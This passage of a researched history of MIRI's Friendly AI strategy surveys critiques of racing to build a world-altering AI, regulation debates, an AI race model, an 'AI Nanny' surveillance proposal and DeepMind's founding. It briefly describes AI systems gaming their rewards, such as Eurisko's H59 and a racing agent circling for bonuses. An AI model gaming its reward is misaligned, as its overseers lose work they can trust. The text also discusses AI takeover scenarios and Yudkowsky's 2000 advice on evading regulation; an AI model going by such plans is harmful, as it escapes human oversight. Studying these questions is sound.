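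He published his criticism in May 2012 as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why he did not recommend donating to the Institute. He repeated the argument for AI that works as a tool, and added that the Institute had few accomplishments or expert endorsements to show that it was equal to its task. He also considered a case in which the Institute had built an AGI, had an argument it considered airtight that the AGI was Friendly, and had shown this argument to a hundred of the world's ablest and most relevant experts. If the Institute then switched the AGI on, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent.

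Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. But if it is even roughly right, the 0.8 in the worked example is far too optimistic, and nobody should build the machine, early or late. He had made a similar point to Tallinn the year before, writing that nobody could be confident enough in an AGI that had modified itself beyond recognition, even after thorough checks. He cited a comment by Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, to illustrate his worry.

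### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Dai had opposed the Institute's plan since 2004, when he suggested that the Institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and by exploring other routes, such as studying human thought and preparing for intelligence augmentation. In August 2013 he argued in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that a team building a Friendly AI would need complete and correct answers to a wide range of philosophical problems, and that past attempts to solve such problems gave little reason to expect them. In the discussion that followed, he mentioned the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, which had once looked very good but later turned out to be incomplete. He did not see how a team could become confident that its own ideas would not also prove incomplete.

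In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) argued that people could have known at the time that the plan was bad, even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy. He gave five reasons. The team was relying on its own theory of what morality is. It might miss hidden problems. If it succeeded, a few people would at some point hold the power to change or destroy the world. Most of the world would not have agreed to this. Finally, the plan encouraged others to join the race. This last charge depends largely on the history of DeepMind.

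The objection about hidden problems is the most damaging, because Dai put it as a dilemma. He argued that a small team could never justify enough confidence in its design to launch it, so the plan was pointless if the team was cautious and reckless if it launched anyway. He cited cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs and found a wrong assumption in them only after the whole field had been free to examine them for years. Cryptography is a simpler and much older subject than Friendly AI, and its experts have strong incentives to find one another's mistakes, while a team that depended on speed and secrecy would not have outside experts checking its work.

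One participant in the discussion thought this proved too much. Many amateurs are overconfident about the security of their own systems, but an expert can still know that a system is secure in certain respects and under certain assumptions. The participant thought a team could try to solve the problem, check its solution repeatedly, and not build the AI if the solution failed. Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers examined a design over years or decades, through institutions meant to correct for human bias. MIRI had never planned anything like that, and he thought it could not have done so without giving up speed and secrecy.

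Dai's argument is the stronger one about the launch. Experts in cryptography have learned from seeing hundreds of systems fail, and nobody will have that experience with superhuman AI before the first one runs. But a plan that ends without a launch might still be useful. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had already suggested that if one group solved Friendliness while another was finishing an AGI, somebody might combine the two. The careful group would have to publish its work or approach its rival, which conflicts with racing in secret.

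Dai's complaint about morality concerned Yudkowsky, who he said had claimed to have solved metaethics, the study of what moral statements mean and whether they can be true. Dai thought it was a bad idea to put such a theory into an AI under a deadline while most professional philosophers still disagreed with it. Somebody asked whether the approval of most philosophers would be reassuring, since a whole field can be wrong. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't justify relying on one person. In an earlier exchange, Dai had asked how the rest of a team would catch its only philosopher's mistakes.

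The researcher Steven Byrnes replied to the post as a whole, partly as devil's advocate. He accepted that most of the objections described serious dangers but thought nobody could avoid them, because somebody would eventually build a superhuman AI. He argued that a large international project, like the CERN physics laboratory, would also rely on contested philosophy, miss hidden problems and leave a few people with enormous power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would finish first. He said the case for MIRI's plan had always been that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, so a critic had to offer a better one.

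Byrnes was right to ask for a comparison. But even if every builder has the same faults, adding another doesn't help unless it is more careful than the rest or can stop them. The Institute thought it met both conditions. A different participant thought nobody should build AGI, but that it might be right to build a safe one first if somebody was going to build one anyway. Dai would not endorse this because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. The same objection applies to the Institute, since a rival who reasoned this way about it would feel equally justified in racing against it.

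Dai preferred to raise human intelligence first, by cloning exceptional people or selecting embryos, and to delay AI until these children had grown up. Byrnes objected that existing geniuses had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so more of them would probably bring the same result sooner. Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building a Friendly AI directly had drawn people away from this alternative, though he had no direct evidence. Dai had also once quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky considered and rejected this approach. Another participant called that "a fairly tepid rejection" but was surprised by it, having thought Yudkowsky favoured enhancing human intelligence and simply happened to work on Friendly AI.

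Dai also thought the world had been lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short. If they had almost worked, he believed, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world. The Institute had made the same argument about careless projects. Its good intentions and years of thinking about goals would have made it safer than Webmind, but one undetected mistake in its design could have been just as fatal.

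### "As necessary"

Not everyone in the 2025 discussion agreed that MIRI had ever planned to do this. Dai first described the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed the wording to a "world-altering" Friendly AI after Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, objected. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade. He remembered them wanting to make progress on the technical problem, create a field that could help solve it, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. Dai replied that he meant an earlier period, and that people at MIRI had held different intentions, with Yudkowsky the keenest to help build an AI himself.

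The documents of 2012 and 2013 support both men to some extent. Muehlhauser's strategy series *AI Risk and Opportunity* treats a Friendly AI team as one possible investment among several, along with raising awareness and studying ways to confine an AGI. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (June 2013), Muehlhauser explained that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on MIRI's new bylaws. The organisation would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to try. He added that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something that could do the same job, creating the Friendly AI.

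Yudkowsky made his position clearer that October, in the conversation that Open Philanthropy later published. He said he had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated AGI project thirty years later and showing it a set of results. The work could happen outside "MIRI's basement", but only in a project whose concern for safety he considered reasonable. He was gathering people to do the research, not to influence somebody else's project. Thirteen years after its founding, MIRI had become less certain about who would build the AI, but Yudkowsky still expected a careful group to build it directly.

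Whether this was necessary depended on how other builders would behave as AGI came closer. One contributor to *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a 2013 forum discussion, thought they would behave better than the Institute feared. The contributor argued that people such as Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, had considered the risk and thought it was too early to act, but would work on controlling AGI if they saw it approaching or were creating it themselves. The reply was that even a perfectly controlled AI can be extremely dangerous, because most people are not very altruistic.

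A member of MIRI's staff gave Dai a more modest defence of the research, arguing that even if the problem was extremely hard, an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would be better than one with 40. This is close to what Legg had argued in 2008, and it depends on partial safety being worth having, which Nesov had denied. The staff member also expected that if MIRI or a successor finished first, its lead would not be large. A small lead would leave little time for the outside review that Dai wanted. The new bylaws did not specify how close a careless rival had to be before building became necessary, or who would decide.

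## Proposals to regulate or slow dangerous AI work

The Institute put far less effort into persuading governments to regulate or slow its rivals, which could have gained it time, than into designing a Friendly AI or talking to other developers. In its first years it was openly hostile to the idea. None of the core strategies in its 2011 plan was a campaign for new laws. By then Carl Shulman had begun to study how an AI treaty might work, but only as academic research.

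### Ready to leave the country

In January 2000 Yudkowsky saw regulation mainly as an obstacle. He expected many people to dislike the Singularity, on principle or because they had learned their reactions from Star Trek. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he told supporters to prepare to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they passed. He thought that a complete and enforceable American ban was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and that lawmakers were more likely to cut off government funding or force projects to disclose their work.

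Even so, he could think of a few laws inconvenient enough to drive the project to Australia or, if necessary, China, though he saw no need to name them. He wanted backups in several offshore locations so that nobody could stop the project from taking its work with it. He had a slight hope that legislators would see reason if it was clear that a ban would just send the industry abroad. If they passed a complete ban anyway, the volunteers could go underground, hiding their identities and submitting encrypted code.

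Yudkowsky had published advice on how to run an AI project that could move abroad and continue in secret. The advice followed from his belief that AI would rescue people from nanotechnology and that any delay was therefore dangerous. It looks worse given the Institute's later fear of careless AI projects, because a regulator trying to prevent them would need to stop projects from moving abroad or continuing in secret.

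### What Congress would produce

By June 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that programmers had to design good goals. This gave him a reason to want rules for other builders, but he still opposed them, using new arguments. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", because a committee would enforce whatever sounded most plausible. Almost everyone who discussed the subject wanted something like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which a robot cannot break. Yudkowsky thought this approach misunderstood AIs, and that lawmakers would see dangerous loopholes in the features that let an AI correct its own goals.

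He also doubted that anyone could enforce a good rule. An inspector might check whether a program had a particular feature, but not whether its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their morals to it. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that they can change separately. Programmers who understood the idea would try to do it anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked modular.

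This is a strong objection to laws that specify how an AI should think, but a government could have passed simpler laws requiring AGI projects to register, or to install the counter of unsupervised changes that Yudkowsky himself recommended. An inspector can check for a counter without judging whether the AI is good.

Yudkowsky had little faith in expert review either. He argued that a board of eminent scientists would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that its interference with all the others might do more harm than good. He preferred to trust that the brightest researchers would tend to have the most advanced projects. His own history counts against this, since he was a bright researcher who had been willing to gamble on an AI's goals less than eighteen months earlier.

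Yudkowsky aimed his arguments against a ban at Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called in Wired in April 2000 for humanity to give up several dangerous technologies. Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must do this, and Yudkowsky answered that if humanity could act together in this way, it could more easily end world hunger. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt progress in computing to first persuade every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Unless that progress stopped, he argued, cheaper computing would eventually bring AI within reach of a lone hacker in a basement. He also argued that a ban would drive projects out of public view and stop academics from learning about Friendly AI.

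He recommended what he called selective support, choosing the technology you like and trying to accelerate it. This helps a little even if only a few people do it, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power. That was a good reason for an organisation with a handful of staff to stay out of politics, and it probably explains the Institute's priorities better than his low opinion of Congress does.

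### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Institute trusted researchers too much. In his critique of 9 May 2003, he predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. A company would give its AI the goal of making profits, and a government would want political and military power. Individual researchers could not prevent this, because these organisations would hire them, buy their ideas or forbid them to publish. He therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to act, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

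Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard was afraid of the wrong thing. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, and the real danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build an AI devoted to its profits would fail, because it would not understand how to give an AI any goal reliably. People who fought over the AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also said that no guidelines he wrote could make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them themselves.

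He then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's proposal, and rejected them all:

- AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory and type of AI.
- No AI improves itself rapidly, so there is no decisive "first" AI.
- Anyone can reliably give an AI whatever morality they choose.
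- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- Officials can identify choices in the design that matter to society, and the public gains more by controlling them than it loses by overruling more competent builders.

Yudkowsky conceded that if AIs could not improve themselves rapidly, he might treat them as a matter for ordinary politics.

On 26 May, Hibbard considered whether to ban AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought a ban was politically unlikely, because AI would keep creating wealth and relieving people of work, and technically impossible unless the whole world stopped making progress. He believed leaving AI alone was politically impossible, because voters who had grown up with frightening science fiction would demand action once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence. He also put the probability of an unsafe AI without regulation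 close to 1. He therefore concluded that regulation was the best of several bad choices.

Hibbard answered the fear that lawbreakers would win by arguing that they would have to hide their large computers and skilled staff, while the government could put enormous resources into a safe project. The American federal budget was about $2.3 trillion, and he imagined something like the Manhattan Project. His argument is strong only if AI needs vast resources, and the Institute believed a small team could build it. He was less convincing about countries that refused to regulate. He hoped that democracies would cooperate more by then, and that their wealth would let them finish first.

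His standard for a safe AI was weaker still. He wanted AIs to value human happiness, which they would recognise from people's faces, voices and body language. But an AI that scores itself by happy faces may score higher by controlling the faces than by improving people's lives, much as Eurisko's H59 raised its own score without discovering anything. Writing this standard into law would have supported Yudkowsky's doubts about Congress.

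When the Institute asked for a regulation that a government could enforce, Hibbard drafted one. He also accused the Institute of contempt for democracy, which reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that represented the whole human species, but he did not think people needed to vote on it.

### How much warning there would be

In the message Hibbard was answering, Goertzel wrote that a soft takeoff would leave time for government regulation and careful peer review, and that much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he admitted was not very reassuring.

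Hibbard thought the first intelligent machines were decades away, because no one was making real progress on connecting words to experience. A program cannot reason well about horses, for example, if it has never connected the word "horse" with the sight, sound or smell of one. He expected the Singularity to come years or decades after the first intelligent machines, since even a very intelligent machine would need a lot of experience to become wise. But he believed intelligence would eventually increase very quickly. Hibbard's proposal was therefore based on the assumption that there would be plenty of warning before a takeoff, and Yudkowsky was wrong to suggest that it assumed no takeoff at all.

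The amount of warning matters because governments are slow. If a legislature needs five years to set up a working regulator after machines first alarm the public, and takeoff comes fifteen years after that alarm, the regulator has ten years to act. A takeoff within a week of the alarm may come before the legislature has held a hearing.

Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky wanted to restrict the AI projects that existed in 2003. Hibbard thought regulation would be counterproductive while nobody had anything close to real intelligence. They disagreed about whether to prepare for a later political fight. Since nobody knew how fast a takeoff would be, the Institute had good reason to make some preparations, such as drafting simple rules and getting to know officials. Yudkowsky was confident that there would be a hard takeoff, so this looked like a waste of time to him.

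### Raising human intelligence first

Wei Dai proposed delaying AI and raising human intelligence before building it. The aim was to have many more people with an IQ of 180 or higher, like the mathematician John von Neumann. All significant AI efforts would have to wait until some of them had grown up to work on Friendly AI.

The plan depended on the delay. Even if the first children had been born immediately, they would have needed about 25 years to become researchers. The AGI-09 survey implied a 2.2 per cent chance each year that somebody else would build an AGI, which comes to 42 per cent over 25 years. Dai therefore needed a generation of the kind of worldwide restraint that Yudkowsky thought impossible, although it is easier to ask people to wait for a fixed period than to give up AI for ever.

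Steven Byrnes objected that more geniuses would also speed up careless AI, and he considered several ways to save the plan. He doubted that the new geniuses would see dangers that other very clever people miss, because he had found little connection between intelligence and good judgement about AI risk. They might make better decisions as leaders, but millions of people are already more intelligent than some of their leaders. Parents could perhaps select embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but Byrnes replied that the science for this did not exist and that, even if it did, parents would have no special reason to choose the traits that help with AI safety.

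Whether Dai is right depends on what holds careless AI back. If it is mainly a lack of computing power, as Yudkowsky's 2001 argument implies, extra geniuses would help safety more than they would help careless builders, who could eventually succeed without them. Byrnes believes that superhuman AI needs ideas much more than computing power, in which case geniuses would speed up both safety work and careless AI. The most capable systems of 2026 rely on enormous amounts of computing power, which slightly supports Dai's view, though their builders needed new ideas too.

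### Why a takeoff makes cheating attractive

Supporters of the Singularity often said that attempts to regulate AI would fail because countries compete, and sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered how AI differs from nuclear weapons. In the outline of a later paper, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) concluded that controlling AI would benefit countries more than controlling nuclear weapons, but would be harder.

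Nuclear weapons can still protect a country whose military drones are slightly worse than its enemy's, but they may not protect one that is slightly behind in an AI takeoff. If the leader's AIs can do ten years of ordinary research in a month, a rival that starts three months later begins thirty years behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. A three-month delay is realistic. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it.

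Other countries can still punish a country that secretly builds a nuclear bomb, but one that secretly completes a takeoff may be powerful enough to ignore them. This makes it much more tempting to cheat on an AI treaty, and it means inspectors have to find the project before it finishes. If a secret project takes two years and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding it each year, it will finish undetected a quarter of the time. To reduce this to 1 per cent, inspectors need a 90 per cent chance each year.

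Such high odds would be hard to achieve. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Shulman and Armstrong thought verification would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both in every country that signed. Inspectors would need to know what the best programmers were working on and what the largest computers were running. Even then, they might miss a lone programmer with a good theory and an ordinary PC.

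Countries had stronger reasons to agree on controlling AI than on controlling nuclear weapons. An additional nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat to countries that have nuclear weapons or allies with them, but an AI project could kill everyone by accident, and tests of a weak AI might not reveal the danger. Shulman and Armstrong expected a complete ban to require strong evidence of a high risk in the near future, because AI also promised enormous benefits. They were more hopeful about an agreement to develop AI carefully and share the benefits. MIRI's researchers now want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such an agreement, with verification as a key part.

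A reader of the 2011 outline asked whether a race between companies deserved attention too. It did, since companies or small research groups ran most of the projects the Institute had worried about. A government can regulate a company in its own territory without a treaty, but it first has to notice that a small company is dangerous.

### A race in which everyone knows the danger

Shulman and Armstrong had promised a mathematical model of an AI race, which they published with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in October 2013 as *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). MIRI notes that Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow there. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for total safety.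 Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions. If *μ* is large, capability largely decides who wins and a team gains little by neglecting safety, but even a weak team can win by taking risks if *μ* is small.

The teams may also dislike one another. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

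In one example, two teams have *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both begin with a safety level of 0.8, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Each extra victory is worth about 0.8, so it gains 0.008. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival does the same. They continue until both reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

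Each team ends up with a 25 per cent chance of building a safe AI. If both had kept to total safety, each would have had a 50 per cent chance, so both would benefit from agreeing to do so. But either team could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, because the first cut of 0.01 from total safety adds about 0.01 to its chance of building a safe AI and takes away only 0.005.

In general, teams that know nothing about capability choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that is 1 or more. With five teams instead of two, the safety level in the example falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but a team that wins only a fifth of the time has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous.

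Information about teams' capabilities usually increases the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams try to compensate by taking more risks. In the two-team example, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The winner's average capability is two thirds, so its average safety is one third and the chance of disaster is about 67 per cent.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it still has to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose it leads by 0.2. If it kept its safety level at 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.3. The leader therefore lowers its own safety level to 0.2, so that the runner-up could only draw level by giving up all precautions. The average lead between two teams is a third, so the chance of disaster is again about 67 per cent.

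The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

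Reducing enmity between teams always helps. In the first two-team example, halving it removes the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, the last of which also reduces the number of teams. They note that secrecy can make a race safer but hinders trust. Treaty inspectors who report each project's progress may encourage teams to take more risks, unless the treaty also requires a minimum level of safety.

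Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for a real AI race, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome for everyone, which Hanson doubted, and that every team could be perfectly safe if it accepted a slower pace. The teams in the model race despite understanding the danger exactly, whereas the Institute mainly feared builders who didn't recognise it.

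The model therefore helps show when persuasion is enough. Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would take only about a tenth of the effort of building an AI, which corresponds to a high *μ*. In that case, explaining the danger to developers might be enough, because once they understood it they would have little reason to neglect safety. If *μ* is low, a team can fully understand the danger and still cut its precautions, so it also needs an agreement that its rivals will keep.

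### An AI to hold back other AIs

In 2012 Goertzel proposed that an AI could enforce the delay. He had mentioned an "AGI Nanny" as one option in his essay on the Scary Idea, and he now described an AI Nanny that would be only mildly more intelligent than people and have wide powers of surveillance. It would hold back the Singularity until people understood how to bring it about safely, and it might also protect them from other dangerous technologies, such as nanotechnology.

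An AI nanny could do the monitoring that Shulman and Armstrong thought a treaty would need, without an enormous staff of inspectors. They had made a similar suggestion, that if early AI systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those countries might use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on.

But developers would have to build the AI nanny before anyone had solved the problem of specifying an AI's goals. The nanny would have to stop other people's AIs from becoming too powerful, limit its own self-improvement, and eventually give up control. A mistake in any of these goals could leave humanity under permanent surveillance by a machine it could not remove. The nanny's builders would also hold great power over everyone else, which conflicts with Goertzel's distrust of elites that claimed to know what was best.

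*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a forum post by one of the Institute's sympathisers, makes a similar proposal ("FOOM" is slang for a hard takeoff). It suggests building a "marginally Friendly" AI that would improve itself only to a limited extent. Its sole goal would be to prevent anything from seizing the world's computing resources until the Institute's own design was ready. With no other goal, it might destroy the computers or kill the people who could misuse them. To prevent this, its builders would already need much of the understanding of goals that they hoped to gain during the delay.

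## DeepMind: a project from the same circle

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to build an AGI. No law or treaty restrained the company. Legg had argued with the Institute for years, and Hassabis found an investor through its annual conference. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. It came closer to what the Institute had feared than any other small AGI company whose founders the Institute knew, but it used a method the Institute had not expected.

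### How Legg came to AGI

Legg, a New Zealander, was studying general theories of intelligence before the Institute existed. In 1996 he wrote his master's thesis at the University of Auckland on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction. It predicts using every program that could have produced the data so far, with more weight on shorter programs. After the digits 01010101, for example, a program that repeats "01" is shorter than one that prints those eight digits and then switches pattern, so the method gives a high probability to 0 as the next digit.

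According to an article that Wei Dai summarised in 2025, a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 introduced Legg to the idea of AGI. This account is second-hand, and Legg could also have encountered the idea at Webmind, where he worked for Goertzel. Webmind closed in April 2001, and the two later popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" when most researchers considered the subject disreputable. Yudkowsky's talk may have shown Legg what AGI could do to the world, but Legg did not need it to learn the mathematics or to meet people who were trying to build AGI.

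Legg's later ties to the Institute are clearer. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, and the Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for it. That year he also told Yudkowsky that a group that solved Friendliness first would probably lose the race. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked about his current work, and Legg listed neural networks, the safety of advanced AI, and cognitive bias in financial markets. He met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Legg had a research post in computational neuroscience.

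### The Summit and the investors

In August 2010 Hassabis, then 34, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* says he seemed to be trying to control his nerves as he walked to the podium, where he announced a talk on different approaches to building AGI. Peter Thiel, one of the Institute's larger donors, also funded the conference. According to an account reproduced on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing. The article Dai summarised says Yudkowsky introduced them.

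These accounts are compatible, but they don't explain why Thiel's firm invested. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's Founders Fund. In a podcast interview that Shortform (2026) summarises, Mallaby says Nosek championed DeepMind when most people saw AI as a dead end, and that Thiel encouraged his partners to make unpopular bets. If so, the Institute gave Hassabis a place to speak and probably an introduction, but someone else had to be convinced that the company could succeed.

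Jaan Tallinn, who defended the Institute to Karnofsky in 2011, also became an investor. By his own account, he took no part in DeepMind's first round of funding. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He had told Karnofsky that if anyone made the Institute's work irrelevant, it would probably be "neuroscientists and AGI startups". DeepMind was an AGI start-up whose chief executive, Hassabis, was a neuroscientist. Tallinn also told Karnofsky that the world needed many more research groups that cared about safety, commercial or not, and that he knew of only two to five. An investor with these views could reasonably have hoped to make a company like DeepMind more careful.

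### Learning from reward

Yudkowsky's seed AI was to start from abilities that its programmers had designed by hand. Legg's approach began with prediction and reward.

He based it on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to predict the consequences of its possible actions, then chooses those with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because the calculation would never finish, but a real program can approximate it. Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that building an extremely good predictor solves much of the problem, and that adding search and a reward signal can turn the predictor into a powerful general agent.

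Legg's thesis also proposed a measure of intelligence. Let *V* be the reward an agent can expect in a given environment, and *K* the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's intelligence is the sum of 2^(−*K*) × *V* over all the environments a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg acknowledged to Patel that the program lengths depend on the choice of computer and that nobody can calculate the sum. Under this definition, an agent can be intelligent regardless of how it works, even if its builders don't understand it.

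One practical way to learn from reward is temporal-difference learning, which Legg also mentioned to Despres. The program estimates how well each situation will turn out, and corrects the estimate as soon as it observes what happens next. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning a game at 50 per cent, makes a move, and then estimates it at 70 per cent. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52 per cent. Over many games, information about which positions lead to a win spreads back from the final moves to the opening.

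Most games have too many positions to list, so the program can use a neural network to make the estimates. The network is made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until similar positions get sensible, similar estimates. Programmers choose the network's structure and the reward but do not write the strategy. Lenat, by contrast, had to describe the fleet game to Eurisko in 146 concepts and throw out its bad rules every morning. A neural network can often do better with just more data and a larger computer.

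In June 2011 Legg told Alexander Kruel that once a human-level AGI existed, the people who understood it would probably scale it up well beyond human ability before it began to improve itself. He didn't know how fast it would advance after that. It might be very fast, or extra computing power might bring smaller and smaller gains. In the Institute's scenario, self-improvement began earlier and brought a weak program up to human level.

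Legg also told Kruel that he would be convinced AGI was near if a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it could perceive and apply its understanding of one game to another. The same spring, Karnofsky had doubted that trial and error could produce an AGI at all. He argued that a program can teach itself chess because people can simulate chess perfectly, but that a program learning general intelligence this way would seem to need a perfect simulation of the real world.

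Karnofsky's objection is a good one if the program learns only from simulated games. Developers later avoided much of the problem by training networks to predict vast amounts of human writing, which contains much information about the world. Legg told Patel that these language models fitted his thesis because they are extremely good at predicting sequences. But he did not think prediction alone would take them truly beyond their training data. He gave the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which found its famous Move 37 by identifying it as unlikely but plausible and then searching through its consequences.

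### What the Institute had said about neural networks

Before 2012 the Institute discussed neural networks mainly as examples of how AI could go wrong. In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky retold a story, which he admitted might be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It did well on their photographs but failed on new ones. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

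The story describes a real danger, because a system that learns from reward can acquire the wrong goal in the same way Eurisko did with H59. For example, a program rewarded for points in a racing game might drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finish the race. But warning that learning can go wrong is different from predicting that it will lead to AGI. No public warning by the Institute about DeepMind itself from before 2012 has come to light.

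The Institute's 2001 guidelines would also have been hard for DeepMind to follow. A trained network has no list of goals that a programmer could put Friendliness at the top of, because whatever it aims at is spread across its connections. Training makes a vast number of small changes that nobody watches individually, so the guidelines' counter of unwatched improvements would either have stopped the work almost at once or have had to ignore training.

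### Its resources and its chances by 2012

In funding and staff, DeepMind did not look much stronger than the companies that had failed. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a summary of a podcast about AI, gives Thiel's early investment as $2.5 million. That figure is approximate at best, but it would have paid for ten researchers for two years if each cost $125,000 a year. Webmind had employed up to 45 people on its AI alone. DeepMind had more money than the Institute, whose revenue in 2010 was about $0.9 million. It had much less than IBM could have spent on Joshua Blue.

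DeepMind's main advantage was that its method would benefit directly from faster computers and more data. Goertzel and Lenat had also wanted more computing power, but they first had to find the right knowledge and the right format for it. Google gave DeepMind more computing power than any start-up could have afforded. By 2025 the laboratory, which had merged with another of Google's AI groups, had about 6,000 employees.

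Nobody had good reason to expect an AGI from DeepMind by the end of 2012. Legg told Kruel that he put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. If the first 10 per cent is spread evenly over the years, about 2 per cent falls before 2013, for all projects in the world combined. In December 2011 Legg published a probability curve that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028, which leaves practically no chance for 2012. DeepMind's chance of success in its first two years was therefore well under 1 per cent.

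In the same December post, Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. When the eight years were up, one reader of Kruel's interview thought separate systems had learned each ability but nobody had combined them. Others later suggested that Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, roughly met the description. If they are right, Legg's prediction was about three years too early, a much smaller error than Goertzel's or Voss's.

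Legg's main forecast has hardly changed. He still gives a 50 per cent chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, though he now specifies a "minimal AGI" that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects an AGI that covers the whole range of human thought, including the invention of scientific theories, three to six years later. His consistency doesn't make the forecast accurate, and 2028 has not arrived. But in 2011 he expected the work to take decades, whereas the founders of earlier companies had promised results in a few years.

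### What became of the original fear

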